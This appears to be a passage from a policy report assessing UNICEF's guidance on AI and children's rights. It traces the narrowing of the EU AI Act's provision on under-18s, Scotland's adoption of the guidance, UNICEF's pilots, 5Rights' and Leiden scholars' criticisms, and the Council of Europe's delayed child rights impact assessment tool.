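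The negotiators then weakened the provision by removing the requirement for "specific" consideration and the mention of children's access. Under the final text, the provider has to consider only whether the system, "in view of its intended purpose", is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and some of the applicants are 16-year-olds looking for apprenticeships. Under the 2021 wording, the company would have had to consider these teenagers because the software was likely to affect them. Under the final wording, it could argue that it intended the software for adult recruitment and that harm to teenagers was unlikely. A regulator might reject that argument, but it would have been harder to make under the 2021 wording. The change moved the Act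 further from UNICEF's guidance, which covers systems that affect children as well as systems designed for them.

### What children's organisations say is missing

Campaigners think the most important gap is the number of systems left off the high-risk list. An AI companion made for teenagers does not count as high-risk merely because teenagers use it, so its maker does not have to follow Article 9. In June 2023, as the final negotiations began, Eurochild (2023) and its partners objected that even companies designing products for children's education or development might not have to consider the risks. The final Act addresses this objection only for the educational uses on its list.

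AI systems can also affect children who never use them. Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, a German children's charity, mentions AI in public administration, medical diagnosis, age estimation and behaviour monitoring. The high-risk list covers some but not all of these uses.

Enforcement is another concern. Eurochild and its partners said in 2023 that the threshold for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and the burden of proving a breach, did not take account of children's needs. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices give some help with interpretation, including the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges for digital rewards. But the guidelines are not binding, and a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office (2025) welcomed efforts to regulate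 AI but said that children needed stronger rules and enforcement, and a framework based on their rights.

Campaigners also had to defend parts of the Act they had already won. In its 2026 amendment, the Commission wanted to remove a registration duty for companies that decide their system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list. Without registration, outsiders would find it harder to spot a company that had wrongly exempted itself. Eurochild and 5Rights opposed the change, supported by more than 80 signatories, according to Eurochild's *Children’s Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but shortened the form. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* presents this as a partial success.

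5Rights had also asked how risk management systems would interpret and address risks to children. The Act leaves much of this to technical standards and Commission guidelines. The European Commission's summary, *Article 9*, mentions under-18s only in connection with testing, although the legal text applies the duty to the whole risk management process. For toys and some other products, the amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 9 where product safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2027, a year before the duties apply to such products.

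## Has a voluntary document changed what governments and companies do?

The guidance has had a visible effect in Scotland. The government adopted it in 2021, and the head of the organisation carrying out the country's AI strategy later gave the adoption as a reason for a project with children. An effect on AI products is much harder to show. Eight organisations tried out the 2020 draft, but UNICEF chose them and ran the trials to improve the text, not to measure results. In December 2024 the 5Rights Foundation wrote that neither governments nor companies had yet acted on the guidance. This overlooks what Scotland did, but it may be close to the truth for the AI industry.

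### Scotland's adoption

In his 2021 interview with UN News, Vosloo said that the Scottish Government had "officially adopted" the guidance in its *Artificial intelligence strategy*, released that March. In the strategy, the government promises that it "will also adopt" the guidance, but two sentences later it says only that it "will consider its nine requirements in our work", which leaves it free not to follow them.

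The Scottish Government then lists all nine requirements, with UNICEF's captions in a child's voice, such as "Ensure my privacy in an AI world." It sets no deadline or test for them there, though it promises to review its principles regularly. It cites the 2020 draft, which UNICEF was still revising, but this made little practical difference because version 2.0 kept the same nine requirements.

Scotland had more reason than most countries to adopt the guidance. Its government was already working with UNICEF and the University of Edinburgh on using data to help children, and it was preparing to write the Convention on the Rights of the Child into Scottish law. Vosloo attributed the adoption partly to the government's commitment to the Convention.

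The clearest result was a three-stage project in which children explored AI and their rights. Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish AI Alliance, which the government had made responsible for advancing the strategy. The partners wanted the findings to inform the strategy, and their report on the second stage cites version 2.0 of the guidance. Steph Wright, who heads the Alliance, wrote in her foreword to the project's final report (Children's Parliament, 2026) that "it felt only right" to empower children because Scotland had adopted UNICEF's guidance and the Convention was on its way into law.

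This is good evidence of implementation because someone in charge named the guidance as a reason for acting. UNICEF had asked governments to include children and to spread knowledge of their rights, and the Scottish partners did both. The Alliance also offers a course, *Why Children's Rights Matter in AI*, for people who work with AI and data. But Wright gave both the guidance and the Convention as reasons, and the Convention might have been enough on its own. Consulting children and training professionals also doesn't show that a Scottish school or council has changed an AI system it uses.

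The Scottish Government has since carried out a child rights and wellbeing impact assessment of its guidance on AI in schools. UNICEF recommends such assessments, but Scotland requires them before introducing policies that affect children's rights, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*. Officials used only four pieces of evidence, and 5Rights had helped to write one of them, an audit of educational AI products. The assessment can therefore be explained without UNICEF's guidance.

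The list of outcomes in the Scottish Government's new strategy, *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, includes AI governance "aligned with OECD principles" but does not name UNICEF's guidance. The government presents the new strategy as building on the old one, so the omission does not mean that ministers have abandoned the guidance, but the emphasis has changed. Among the new outcomes for people who use AI, the only one specifically about young people concerns the skills they will need. UNICEF began its project because governments were treating children mainly as pupils and future workers.

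### The eight pilots

UNICEF invited governments and businesses to try out the 2020 draft, then selected eight public and private organisations in Finland, Japan, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants included the fashion retailer H&M Group, the Nigerian start-up Imìsí 3D, the Finnish start-up SomeBuddy, the Alan Turing Institute and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each organisation used the draft in its own AI work and helped UNICEF write up the lessons. UNICEF wanted them to report what worked and what did not so that it could improve the guidance.

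Piloting the guidance was a sensible way to test a draft, because a team that tries to apply nine requirements to a real product soon finds out which ones are unclear or conflict with each other. The pilots also show that organisations as different as a clothing company and a research institute were willing to try the requirements.

The pilots are much weaker evidence that the guidance changes behaviour. The partners volunteered, UNICEF picked them, and they reported on themselves. An organisation that volunteers for a trial about children's rights probably cares about the subject already and might have made the same changes anyway. To test whether the guidance had a lasting effect, UNICEF would have needed to compare the partners with similar teams that had never seen the draft, and to check a year or two later whether any changes had lasted.

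None of the five partners named here makes a widely used chatbot or runs a large social network. Companies that do can affect far more children and have more to lose commercially from some of UNICEF's recommendations, such as collecting less data.

Vosloo and Penagos wrote in 2021 that more governments, businesses and academics had become interested in piloting the guidance. This interest does not show that any of them adopted it, let alone changed what they did because of it.

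### Recent citations in Ireland and Scotland

Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office included a short section on the guidance in its review of AI and children's rights, *Policy spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The review has about a page on UNICEF, compared with nine on the UN human rights framework and six on the Council of Europe. The ombudsman is independent of the government, so citing the guidance does not commit Irish ministers to anything. The review came out three months before version 3.0 of the guidance.

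The Scottish AI Alliance (2026) cites the 2025 update in a footnote to a report on its first five years. The Alliance already knew the guidance, so the footnote shows continued interest more than new influence.

### "Yet to translate into action"

The sharpest criticism of UNICEF's guidance comes from 5Rights, which credits it with raising awareness but says that it "has yet to translate into action" by states or, above all, by industry. The criticism appears in *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), a concept note 5Rights wrote for the Council of Europe's committee on children's rights, which was considering whether to create such a tool for AI. The committee approved the note in December 2024.

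5Rights argues that existing frameworks, including UNICEF's, do not lead to specific regulatory consequences when an AI system affects children, and that they lack the practical detail officials and companies would need to act.

UNICEF's guidance creates no legal duty and sets out no procedure for following it. If a company that makes a homework chatbot ignores the guidance, no regulator can fine it for doing so. If its managers do want to follow the guidance, their engineers still have to work out which tests to run, what result would count as a failure and what to write down, and an inspector would have no agreed standard to check their work against. UNICEF did provide a planning sheet for software teams, which 5Rights does not mention, but a team can fill it in without proving that its product is safe for children.

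A document can have one of these problems without the other. 5Rights also criticises the EU AI Act, the AI treaty and an early draft of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's general method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The table compares them with UNICEF's guidance and the new tool 5Rights wanted.

| Document | Is there a legal duty to follow it? | Does it give a procedure for assessing AI's effects on children? |
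|---|---|---|
| UNICEF's guidance, version 2.0 | No | General recommendations and a planning sheet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Little detail specific to children |
| AI treaty | Yes for states that join, but only partly for companies | No |
| HUDERIA, 2024 draft | No | Yes, but with gaps on children |
| The tool 5Rights proposed | No | Yes |

The founder of 5Rights had advised UNICEF on the guidance, so 5Rights knew it well and had no obvious reason to belittle it. This makes the criticism more credible. But 5Rights was also arguing for a new tool, and the case for one is stronger if existing documents have failed.

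The note gives no evidence for the claim that nobody had acted, and it does not mention Scotland or the eight pilots. It also calls the guidance a draft, although it links to version 2.0, which was three years old by then. The claim is not true of all governments. It is harder to dispute for industry, where the main counterexamples are a few pilots that UNICEF organised itself.

A Council of Europe (2025) survey also gives no sign that governments were putting more pressure on companies. It asked member states what they had done to make technology safer for children. In 2023, 11 of 22 states reported steps to make businesses meet their responsibilities to children, including through impact assessments. In 2025, only 7 of 29 did. The number acting on the risks and benefits of AI for children was 12 in both years. However, the group of states that answered had changed, and the Council's staff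 think governments may have narrowed their focus rather than lost interest. The survey also did not measure the effect of UNICEF's guidance.

5Rights supports its complaint about missing detail by citing the Alan Turing Institute's 2023 comparison of 13 frameworks, including UNICEF's guidance, the OECD's recommendation and the World Economic Forum's toolkit. According to 5Rights, the institute found that children's rights in AI were getting more attention but remained under-researched, and that children's own views did not get enough weight. The institute was not hostile to UNICEF, and its researcher Mhairi Aitken now sits on UNICEF's advisory group.

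Another set of general principles would probably not help officials who do not know where to begin, because so many frameworks already exist. When 5Rights proposed its own framework, it warned against the "ongoing multiplication of different frameworks".

### What the Leiden scholars objected to

Scholars at Leiden University in the Netherlands had complained about the lack of practical detail four years earlier, when UNICEF asked for comments on its draft. They welcomed the project, but in *Growing up with AI*, on the Leiden Law Blog, they called the draft "far from the practical guidance that it aims to be". They wanted more research into how the principles would work in practice and how they would apply differently to states and companies.

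One of the scholars' examples was the fairness requirement, which UNICEF had captioned "AI must be for all children." They pointed out that non-discrimination means not excluding children or treating them differently on unfair grounds. A school could give every pupil the same AI tutor and still discriminate if the tutor marked some groups unfairly. The Scottish Government copied UNICEF's caption into its strategy a few months later.

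They also objected that the requirement to prepare children for AI presented AI as inevitable. They would rather start by asking what problem needs solving and whether technology is the right solution. Where the harm to children is uncertain, they favoured precaution, which could mean not using AI at all. A better procedure would not fully answer this objection, because a company could assess its AI tutor thoroughly without asking whether the class needed one. UNICEF has kept the requirement in version 3.0.

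The scholars were more doubtful than UNICEF about involving children in design. They argued that children often cannot judge how large the risks are, and that parents may be too keen on a technological solution to notice them. UNICEF could reply that consulting children does not mean letting them decide. But the scholars were right that the draft did not specify how much weight children's views should carry.

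### Can UNICEF answer the criticism?

UNICEF cannot pass laws, so it is unfair to blame it for giving advice instead, but that advice does not help a child whose chatbot comes from a company that ignores it.

A better defence is that voluntary documents can provide ideas and wording for later laws. The recitals of the EU AI Act refer to General Comment No. 25 and to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, neither of which is binding. European governments also told the Council of Europe that its 2018 guidelines on children in the digital environment, also non-binding, were among the main standards they used when preparing laws and policies.

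These three texts carried more official weight than UNICEF's guidance because a UN treaty committee, a Commission expert group or governments backed them. UNICEF's own wording has gone furthest in Scotland, where it entered a strategy rather than a law. UNICEF seems to accept that guidance alone is not enough. In the joint statement that ITU published in November 2025, UNICEF and the other signatories called for clearer and, where necessary, further guidance "to inform effective regulation".

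Version 3.0 partly answers the complaint that the guidance imposes no legal duty. Its first requirement covers regulation, oversight and compliance, so UNICEF is now openly asking governments to create the duties it cannot create itself. Governments can ignore this request as easily as the others. But version 3.0 has been out for only a year, and the EU took about three years to turn its AI proposal into law, so it is too early to call the new approach a failure.

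UNICEF also issued a toolbox for child rights impact assessments in 2025, which addresses the lack of a procedure more directly. 5Rights had predicted that it would cover the digital environment in general, not AI specifically. If that prediction was right, the toolbox would only partly meet the complaint about practical detail, because it would help the homework chatbot company organise an assessment but not test whether the chatbot encourages a lonely 12-year-old to depend on it.

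### The Council of Europe's unfinished tool

5Rights called its proposed tool "CRIA+", after the usual abbreviation for a child rights impact assessment. An organisation would first identify the children an AI system might affect, including those whose data was used to train it and those who never use it but are affected by its decisions. The tool would then link known risks to particular features of AI systems and to each of children's rights. It would cover a system from design to withdrawal and include ways for children to take part.

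The homework chatbot company could, for example, look up the risks of a chatbot that remembers past conversations, then record what it had done about each risk. An inspector could check that record. 5Rights also recommended existing technical standards, including an IEEE standard based on 5Rights' own principles.

The plan in December 2024 was to have a first draft by June 2025 and adopt the final version by the end of that year. The work soon fell behind. According to the Council of Europe's *Twelfth plenary meeting* (2025), 5Rights presented only the main elements of a "possible" tool to the committee in November 2025. The committee told its staff to keep working on it with the Council's AI committee.

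The tool was not on the agenda at the next meeting, in June 2026. The Council of Europe's *Thirteenth plenary meeting* (2026) shows that the committee's main digital topic was social media and mental health. Members also heard about an evaluation of the Council's wider work on children's rights, which found that a growing range of tasks and a lack of dedicated resources had led to uneven progress. That may help explain the delay, though the finding was not about this tool in particular.

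The latest timetable, in the Council of Europe's *CDENF workplan 2025-2027* (2026), scheduled a progress report for late November 2026. The committee plans to examine a draft in May 2027 and adopt the tool in November 2027, almost two years later than 5Rights had proposed. The Council finished the general version first, adopting the HUDERIA method in 2025 and approving a model for applying it in 2026, according to the OECD's *HUDERIA* (2026).

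5Rights did not propose making the tool compulsory. Even if the Council keeps to the new timetable, a company that ignores UNICEF's guidance today could ignore the tool too, unless a government or the EU required companies to use it.
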